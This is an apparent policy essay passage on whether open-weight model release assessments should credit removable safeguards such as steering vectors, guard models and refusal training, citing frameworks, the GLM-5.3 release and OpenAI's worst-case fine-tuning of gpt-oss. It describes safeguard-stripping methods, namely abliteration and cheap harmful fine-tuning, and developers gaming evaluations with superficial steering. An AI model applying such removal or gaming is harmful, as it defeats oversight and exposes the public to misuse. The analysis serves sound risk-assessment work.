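OpenAI says that publishing a model's weights can make an existing assessment, such as one for API release, inapplicable, so that the model needs a new one. Its capability tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and testers should fine-tune that version if OpenAI will publish the weights. Steering therefore cannot reduce the capability rating. Any credit for it belongs in a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm and estimates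 the remaining risk. An internal committee reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

In the same version, OpenAI stopped relying on repeating the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, which it now calls a flawed method. It assesses each safeguard separately instead. This is an improvement for judging steering, because a low score on a steered model shows only that the testers failed to get around the steering vector, and is no evidence that other people will keep the vector in place.

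OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The other developer's model could be open-weight, in which case steering on OpenAI's API might be sufficient partly because people could already download a similar model without steering.

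### Google and Anthropic

Google warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguard, whether Google trained it into the model or deployed it alongside. The warning appears in version 3.1, from April, the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could create a heightened risk of severe harm. It also has lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Before the external release of a model that reaches either kind of level for misuse, deployment mitigations must reduce the risk to an acceptable level and the weights must be adequately secure. Google can treat the security requirement as met if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but the requirement for deployment mitigations still applies.

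When assessing those mitigations, Google may consider how likely someone is to circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. The EU's Code lists the same three possibilities in its rule on safety margins. Some users of a downloadable model will almost certainly run it without an optional steering hook, so a reviewer who took this factor seriously would give the hook little credit.

An open release might still pass, whether or not the steering works, because Google considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protection. If they do, its own model may add little risk. Google's examples of mitigations against misuse include safety training, monitoring, jailbreak detection and user verification. The list does not mention steering, but it is not exhaustive.

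Anthropic has moved away from fixed requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy set capability levels and the mitigations each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not implement them in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, includes a safety roadmap and Risk Reports with provisions for publication and external review. The case for crediting a safeguard would now probably appear in a Risk Report. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so omitted safeguards would be a problem for the company mainly if someone stole the weights.

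### Three zones for open weights

In 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a framework specifically for open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

Developers may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, with baseline safety practices and documentation. The residual risk must be broadly acceptable both for the model and for versions other people might make, including uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations by the developer and hosting platforms. The developer then restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model on an API while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model is found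 to belong in the red zone only after its weights are published, any response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

Steering that users can omit counts for almost nothing under the green-zone rule. A model that would be unacceptably dangerous without steering is not green, however well it behaves with steering. In the yellow zone, steering can count while the developer or an approved host controls the model. A developer could therefore use the same steering vector to justify API access but would have to disregard it when deciding whether to publish the weights.

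Some mitigations other than safety training still apply after the weights are released. The effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data remain in the published model, and Tse and colleagues describe this filtering as one of the most durable defences available. A steering vector saved in the weights file would remain too. Tse and colleagues' statement that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies is therefore too strong if taken literally, and is better read as a warning about controls that depend on the developer's servers, such as usage monitoring.

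Safety training does not deserve full credit as a mitigation either. According to Tse and colleagues, a few harmful training examples can undo it, and current evaluation methods can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. They want developers to report this uncertainty alongside the residual risk, and they recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

Guard models and similar add-ons have a limited role in the framework. Anyone with the weights can easily disable or bypass them, but Tse and colleagues see value in preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated users and giving downstream developers something to build on. These are good reasons to publish a guard model with the weights, but they do little to support a lower rating for catastrophic misuse, because a skilled group trying to build a weapon would be misusing the model deliberately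 and could delete the filter.

Steering appears in the framework only as a form of tampering. Tse and colleagues list it, along with fine-tuning and direct editing of the model, among the techniques evaluators should use to test whether weight-level safeguards survive. The same operation can strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on its sign.

| Framework | How it treats safeguards when the weights are public | Does it name steering as a mitigation? |
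|---|---|---|
| Meta | Adds attackers who can retrain the model; covers omission only by implication | No |
| OpenAI | Can require a new assessment; capability tests should include fine-tuning | Yes, as an illustrative example |
| Google | Accepts that users may be able to remove any safeguard, but may weigh the benefits of openness and the risk from existing models | No |
| Tse and colleagues | Allows full release only if modified versions would also be acceptable | No; lists it as a way to tamper with models |

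### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a staged release before it published the framework with Concordia AI. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would have access to the most sensitive cyber functions. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

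The delay gave Z.ai time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while supporting legitimate defensive testing. The delay also gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and Axios reports that the company claimed GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

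The access restrictions could last only as long as Z.ai controlled the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as temporary guardrails and contrasts them with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used the published weights. If those weights still contain the sensitive functions, everyone who can run the model now has access to them.

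In the framework's terms, Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a yellow-zone model for about two weeks and then as a green-zone model. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of structured access and note that Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. To show that the model belonged in the green zone, Z.ai would have needed to establish that an uncensored version was also acceptable, which tests of the restricted service could not do.

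CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July and found mixed performance on safeguards and security. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyber exploits as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of its improvements to further training, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

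### What model cards disclose

Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Someone downloading the model would expect its card to describe how it behaves with and without safeguards. The card, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed results for hacking tests but has no safety section. Its footnotes list the time limits, sampling settings, maximum output length and some of the websites the model could reach, but not whether any safeguards were on during the tests or how often the model refused. The card also does not identify any safeguards that come with the weights.

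GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that test whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. A refused task would normally count as a failure, so the model probably refused no more than about 15.5% of them. Z.ai may have tested the model without safeguards, in which case the card doesn't show how much the released model would refuse. Otherwise, the safeguards allowed most of this work, and ordinary users can get the same help by asking. Z.ai may have allowed it deliberately, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too.

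The CyberGym score in the card is the same as the one in the August announcement. Z.ai may not have repeated the test after strengthening the safeguards, so the score is no evidence that the safeguards had any effect. The card refers readers to a technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), but that report dates from February, so it cannot describe safeguards Z.ai added in August.

The card also compares GLM-5.3 with recent models from other Chinese developers, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and with closed American models. It gives no information about the safeguards on the Chinese models during these tests. One column is headed "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The card does not explain this label, which may mean that another model answered when Anthropic's Fable 5 did not. If filters blocked some of a closed model's attempts, the comparison would understate what that model could do without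 the filters.

OpenAI disclosed much more in its August 2025 model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models, which covers both the released version and one that OpenAI had fine-tuned for malicious use to estimate the worst case. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach its High threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risks. The release decision therefore did not depend on a safeguard that users could leave out. OpenAI also warns developers in the card that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those on models it hosts.

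Google states in its card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, that all safety testing took place without safety filters, so the results apply to the model that people download. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues reported results with and without an external risk control system. They judged the model's safety to be moderate on its own, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o, and much better with the system. Readers can therefore see how much of the claimed safety would be lost if a host did not install it.

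None of these documents on GLM-5.3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 names steering as a mitigation. OpenAI's framework lists steering as one possible safeguard, but OpenAI did not rely on it when releasing gpt-oss.

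## The case for no credit once the weights are public

People who would give removable safeguards no credit want assessors to rate an open-weight model by what a capable, hostile user could get from it after removing every safeguard. Tse and colleagues write that assessment has to track "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". A developer following this rule might still publish a steering vector or a guard model, but would have to ignore both when deciding whether to release the weights.

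Nobody can recall published weights or update every copy. The argument is that an assessor therefore has to consider whatever anyone may do to the model for as long as it remains useful. Some people will remove its safeguards, and they can then share the modified model. Removing safeguards is seldom difficult. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could tamper with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested.

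### One stripped copy is enough

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine, and professional teams can fully retrain it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer.

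A safeguard that stops only ordinary users works until a professional team strips it and publishes the altered model, which ordinary users can then download. Stopping ordinary users may therefore not remove most of the risk, even though they are the largest group.

Suppose 1,000 people can remove a safeguard, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so and posting the result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. If only 100 people have the skill, the chance falls to about 39%. Making a safeguard harder to remove is therefore worthwhile, but one that thousands of people can remove provides little lasting protection.

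There is good evidence that people share models that have had their refusals removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Abliteration means finding a model's refusal direction and removing it from the weights, a hostile use of the projection edit described earlier. The argument is weaker for more expensive changes, because a group that had spent a million dollars training a model to help with biological weapons would have little reason to publish it and attract attention.

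When steering runs in a separate hook, the weights the developer publishes don't include it, so anyone who downloads them gets the unsteered model without needing a redistributed copy. Redistribution matters for steering mainly when the developer has folded it into the weights.

Running a copy of the model with the intervention removed may still be difficult. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This suggests that fewer people could misuse a very large model, but that would be equally true if the developer had never published a steering vector.

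### Why open weights reach a threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, partly because of what testing can measure. A provider can test a closed model as it will run, with refusal training and monitoring in place. The same test on an open-weight model understates what someone could extract by fine-tuning it. If the threshold is 70 points on some test and fine-tuning adds 15, a model that scores 55 as released has already reached the threshold.

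Another argument for giving no credit is that an open release exposes the model to every group of users at once, in settings the developer cannot observe, and the developer cannot choose who gets access. A given capability is then more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. How much misuse a society can tolerate depends on its defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so an unacceptable release could become acceptable later if those defences improve.

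Assessors should keep the adjustments for fine-tuning and wider exposure separate. If a developer has already fine-tuned its model and measured a score of 70, lowering the threshold by 15 points for fine-tuning would count the same weakness twice. The adjustment for wider exposure would still apply. Tse and colleagues don't quantify either adjustment, so developers have considerable discretion over how far to lower the threshold.

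### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way before releasing it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, because it covers only the version the developer released. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, which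 reward a model for the desired answers.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. To increase its biological capabilities, they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

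They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse.

Crediting a safeguard can make a model look less capable than it is. On a biology test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. An assessor who tested only the released model would have missed this capability.

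The fine-tuned model did less well elsewhere. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, scored lower on the other three, and was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Removing refusals made no difference to the cybersecurity results, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

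Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them, and OpenAI published the weights. A model can therefore pass with its refusals removed, so a no-credit rule would not amount to a ban on open weights.

The study may still have underestimated the worst case. Its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. For an assessor deciding on credit, the change in the model's biology answers matters more than how it ranked among 2025 models.

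### Other tests with the safeguards removed

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines likewise does not treat refusal as a durable safeguard for an open release. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did.

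According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of Apertus, a multilingual model with openly available components, make an abliterated version of each release candidate and give outside evaluators access to it. They also test the unmodified candidates to estimate how safe the model is in ordinary use. A developer can therefore measure how well a safeguard works for ordinary users without letting that result lower the worst-case rating.

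These tests assume different attackers. Abliteration requires far less money and skill than the training in OpenAI's study, so two ratings that are both labelled worst-case may not be comparable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before testing, and proposes doing so by technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. This would make tests of refusal training much easier to compare, but it would hardly affect the rating of a steering hook, because any attacker who can run the model can leave the hook out.

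Few developers publish such tests. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied the evaluation approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none.

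Casper and colleagues found a similar gap in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tampering tests. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them, but then outsiders can't tell whether a model's good safety results depend on something a user can remove. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to cover steering, pruning and direct editing as well as fine-tuning, because a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering may fail under another.

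### How credit can make a release more dangerous

A removable safeguard can do harm if it leads a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. In the earlier invented example, a model's risk was 10 if everyone ran it unsteered and 2 if everyone ran it steered, and the developer accepted anything up to 4. Suppose the developer estimates that 20% of risky use will be unsteered. It calculates an overall risk of 3.6 and publishes the weights. If the true share is 90%, the risk is 9.2.

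Without credit for steering, the developer would have kept the weights private. The people responsible for that 90% would then not have had the model, so the public would have been safer if nobody had found the steering vector.

Giving a safeguard too little credit is easier to correct than giving it too much, because the developer can still publish the weights later, when it has better evidence. Researchers and businesses lose the use of the weights in the meantime, and for some models that loss could be large.

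Credit also affects which safeguards developers build. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers to game evaluations with "superficial safeguards". Steering would suit this purpose well because a developer could adjust its strength until the model passed a refusal benchmark, claim the lower rating and then publish weights as dangerous as before.

This argument assumes that the rating affects the decision to publish the weights. A company under heavy competitive pressure might publish them anyway and find another justification. Denying credit would then make the company's account of the risk more honest but wouldn't keep the weights private.

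### Anthropic's position on open weights

Anthropic's stated position is narrower than the opposition to open weights that it is often seen as leading. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that compared open-weight models to the open-source software underlying much of the internet. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout and attributes the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at much lower cost.

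Dario Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones, because developers struggle to attach safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot take them back. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

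Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei accepts the main premises of the no-credit argument but does not propose a no-credit rule. He thinks testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risks of open weights, and he mentions research on training models in separable modules as one promising method. Mandatory tests would amount to a no-credit rule only if evaluators had to remove the safeguards first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models that compete with free downloads. Amodei denies that this interest motivates his position, and the technical point about guardrails doesn't depend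 on his motives.

### What attackers could already do

Critics object that a worst-case rating leaves out what determined attackers could do without the new model. If an equally capable model is already downloadable, withholding another one may achieve little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release changes risk compared with existing alternatives.

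This is a reasonable objection to a fixed capability threshold, but it doesn't support crediting steering. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and then compared the modified model with other models. If a model modified this way adds little risk, the developer can publish it without counting any safeguards. If it adds a lot, a steering vector doesn't reduce that risk, because attackers will leave it out.

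Özcan and colleagues call the comparison with existing public models a moving target, and point out that OpenAI made the comparison without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no model was much better than the last. If each developer may exceed the best public model by 3 points, eight successive releases can raise that baseline by 24 points. Thinking Machines likewise considers it important, but not sufficient, that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

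The Decoder reports that open-weight models have matched the cyber performance that leading closed models had about four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute regards that gap as time for defenders to prepare. An open release that makes a dangerous capability public four months sooner takes that time away from them, even if the capability was already on its way to the public.

### Whether developers would still build safeguards

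A no-credit rule could also discourage developers from providing safeguards. Steering takes work to develop and test, and a company might skip that work if steering made no difference to the release decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies already have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

Regulators could require safeguards without crediting them. This would fit MacCarthy's call in Tech Policy Press for a legal duty to reduce risks whether or not a developer publishes the weights. Hosts and ordinary users would still benefit from the safeguards, but a company with no other reason to care might spend as little as possible to comply.

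A no-credit rule would still reward safeguards that survive an attack. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data and the model still lacks that knowledge after fine-tuning, its worst-case score falls. The reward is uncertain because filtering does not always work. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect from halving some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, though Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced dangerous knowledge. But this uncertainty at least gives developers a reason to find out which methods survive an attack.

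The objection is strongest for harms that involve no determined attacker. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to have removed its safeguards first, and will usually get whatever the host has installed. A rating based on an attacker with a million-dollar budget is a poor measure of that person's risk, and an assessor who ignored steering in such cases would discard useful evidence.

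## The case for crediting them as one layer among several

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) acknowledges that many people who use an open-weight model have neither the skill nor any reason to remove its safeguards. If a safeguard prevents some of the harm these people would otherwise suffer or cause, it deserves partial credit, even though a determined attacker could switch it off.

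### Safeguards built in and safeguards shipped alongside

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, divides technical safeguards for open weights into two kinds. Model-based safeguards are built into the model itself, for example by filtering its training data or fine-tuning it to resist tampering. Scaffolding-based safeguards are external tools that a developer releases with the model, including content filters and tools that monitor or intervene in its inputs, outputs, written reasoning or "internal cognition". Probes clearly belong in the second group. Steering through a hook also fits there, although the Institute does not name it. A steering vector saved in the weights file would instead be model-based.

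The Institute warns that users can "trivially" disable scaffolding-based safeguards, but it sees the same three uses for them as Tse and colleagues do: preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving downstream developers parts to build with.

Preventing accidents is the best of these reasons for giving credit, because partial adoption brings partial protection. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations with people in distress, and a guard model would catch 80% of those answers. If every deployer ran the guard, the rate would fall to 0.1%. If the guard covered only 70% of the conversations, the average would be 0.22%, still less than half the original rate. An assessor who ignored the guard would predict 0.5% and overstate the harm to users. Biological weapons are different, because one malicious user with an unguarded copy may be enough to cause the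 harm.

External safeguards can also catch accidents that built-in ones miss. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusal training. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may not notice that it has made the model less safe. A separate guard model still works as before because the company hasn't retrained it. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data also leaves a gap, because the model can still use such information if a search tool puts it in the prompt. An output filter might catch the result.

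The layers help less if they fail on the same requests. A guard model trained on much of the same data as the main model may miss the same disguised questions, in which case the 80% in the example would be too high.

Deterring unsophisticated misuse is a weaker reason to credit these interventions. People who host a model themselves run it without a steering hook by default, and they can download copies that more skilled people have stripped of other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues consider takedowns by sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, so credit for deterring them depends partly on whether these sites also remove stripped copies.

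Downstream developers use published safeguards and the models behind them. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into safety classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard, which Thinking Machines cites as a defence built from open weights. The EU's Code lists offering tools to others as a possible mitigation, though these tools reduce risk only once someone installs them.

### Parity with refusal training

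Supporters of crediting these interventions also point out that people can remove the refusal training in an open-weight model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistance fine-tuning in a few minutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker doesn't need to collect the examples, because the model will write them if prompted.

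Developers count safety training as a mitigation in their frameworks, even though users can remove it from an open-weight model. Denying credit to everything a user can remove would exclude nearly every safeguard in such a model. If refusal training gets credit, it is hard to see why steering that produces the same refusals should not.

Filtered training data is the main exception. In an experiment by the Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training.

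Casper and colleagues offer one way to resist the parity argument. Their survey covers only safeguards that work in open releases and that users cannot trivially disable, so it includes tamper-resistant training and leaves out output filters. But they also accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make removal sufficiently onerous. Removability is then a matter of degree, and ordinary refusal training is among the easiest safeguards to remove. An attacker would hardly care whether removing a safeguard costs twenty cents or nothing, so the parity argument is right on this point.

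An assessor can treat the two safeguards consistently by crediting neither, so consistency alone does not show that either deserves credit. Thinking Machines takes a similar approach when it declines to rely on a model's refusals in an open release.

An assessor of accident risk should usually give a hook less credit than refusal training, because self-hosters get refusal training by default but have to install a hook. Both should get almost no credit for preventing deliberate catastrophic misuse.

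Gomes extends the parity argument to closed models. The twenty-cent attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is true of the refusal training, but a company that hosts fine-tuning can also run a guard model on its own servers, monitor use and close accounts. Its customers can train the refusals away but cannot alter the guard model, so the external safeguard is more durable than the refusal training. Which safeguard is more durable therefore depends on who runs the model, a factor that is missing from the parity argument.

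### Marginal risk

The objection that worst-case tests ignore what attackers could already do depends on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains how to assess this risk by comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues use six steps to assess the risk that open models add. The assessor describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk that would exist without open models, and then the existing defences. Next, the assessor presents the evidence that open models add to the risk and estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

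The method gives different results for different harms. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, partly because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared such a model, non-experts could use it far more easily than Photoshop.

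The evidence behind the first of these judgements is now out of date. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had discovered thousands of security flaws nobody knew about, affecting all the leading operating systems and web browsers. The model could also write code that exploited such flaws, with no person directing it. Open models are only months behind. The outdated evidence does not discredit the method, which requires assessors to redo the comparison as models and defences change.

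Developers can also combine marginal and worst-case assessments, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss, with its refusals removed, to existing models. Wallace and colleagues relied on that comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues include society's defences, such as email filters, in the assessment, but this is weak support for counting steering as one more defence. An email filter catches phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and it runs on the recipient's side, where the phisher cannot turn it off. A steering hook would have to run on the phisher's own computer, so although both are layers in a loose sense, the phisher could remove the hook.

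When a model's risk is judged relative to models already available, the case for removable safeguards is stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) expect accidents such as harmful health advice to increase with the number of users. A weapon-maker may gain little from a second model if an equally capable one without safeguards is already available. But each new user of the second model is another person who might receive bad advice, so a guard model or steering vector on it can still prevent harm.

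The choice of baseline can undermine a marginal risk assessment. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. Özcan and colleagues criticise the second kind as a moving target. Williams and colleagues add that a single company's lapse could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at the same time. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

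Kapoor and colleagues do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for release decisions. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### What open-weight developers argued in 2026

In the industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft and Nvidia both published, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter had 25 signatories at first. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, after their absence had become news.

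The letter's signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They say open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions. They take no position on how to rate a safeguard that users can remove. Tying protections to demonstrated harms would work much better for accidents, which leave a record regulators can learn from, than for a pandemic.

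Research on refusals partly supports the signatories' claim about safeguards. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is, including that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusals, only because they could study open weights. But the same discovery that lets a developer strengthen refusals by steering also lets anyone else remove them. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei disputed that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop, and this example supports his point.

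Nvidia came closer to a layered view three days after the letter, when it announced an alliance of companies working on open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* attributes real safety to all the components around an AI agent, including permissions, guardrails and logs, and not just to whether the weights are open. According to Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Along with Other Top Companies is Introducing the Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance acknowledges the risk of guardrail removal but says it also exists in closed systems, and that developers should pair openness with strong safeguards. This is sound advice for a bank that runs its own agents and wants their guardrails on, but someone who runs an agent to attack the bank controls that agent's components and can leave out any of them.

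Thinking Machines is more cautious than the letter. It proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It might start with API access for a few users, then move to monitored public access, and publish the weights only if the evidence justifies it. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate step, since it lets customers adapt the model while the company keeps its guardrails in place.

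Its tests of the Inkling models also varied by type of harm. An outside company, Handshake AI, examined how the models dealt with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. The tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks used versions of the models trained not to refuse.

### Whether withholding a model moves the risk elsewhere

A developer that gets no credit for its safeguards may keep the weights private. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is minimal. Masnick makes the related argument that banning open-weight models would lead developers to build the wider open ecosystem on non-American tools.

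For accidents, this can be a good argument for releasing a model with removable safeguards. Suppose 100,000 people each have one sensitive conversation with an existing open model that gives dangerous advice 0.5% of the time, which makes 500 dangerous answers. A developer then releases a model with a guard that most deployers run, and its average rate is 0.22%. If half the people switch, the total falls to 360. But a popular release also attracts people who had not been using any such model, and about 64,000 of them would bring the total back to 500.

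The evidence that restrictions shift risk elsewhere is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not how many people would turn to a less safe model if one developer withheld its weights, or whether those people would be the dangerous ones.

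Gomes also expects less displacement where people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A developer could offer that alternative even if removable safeguards in an open release earned no credit. The displacement argument therefore counts mainly against withholding a model altogether.

### Rewarding developers for shipping safeguards

Crediting these interventions would also address the worry that developers will stop building safeguards they get no credit for. Williams and colleagues observe that mitigations can be costly and slow, and that a company may ask why it should pay for ones that don't make the world appreciably safer.

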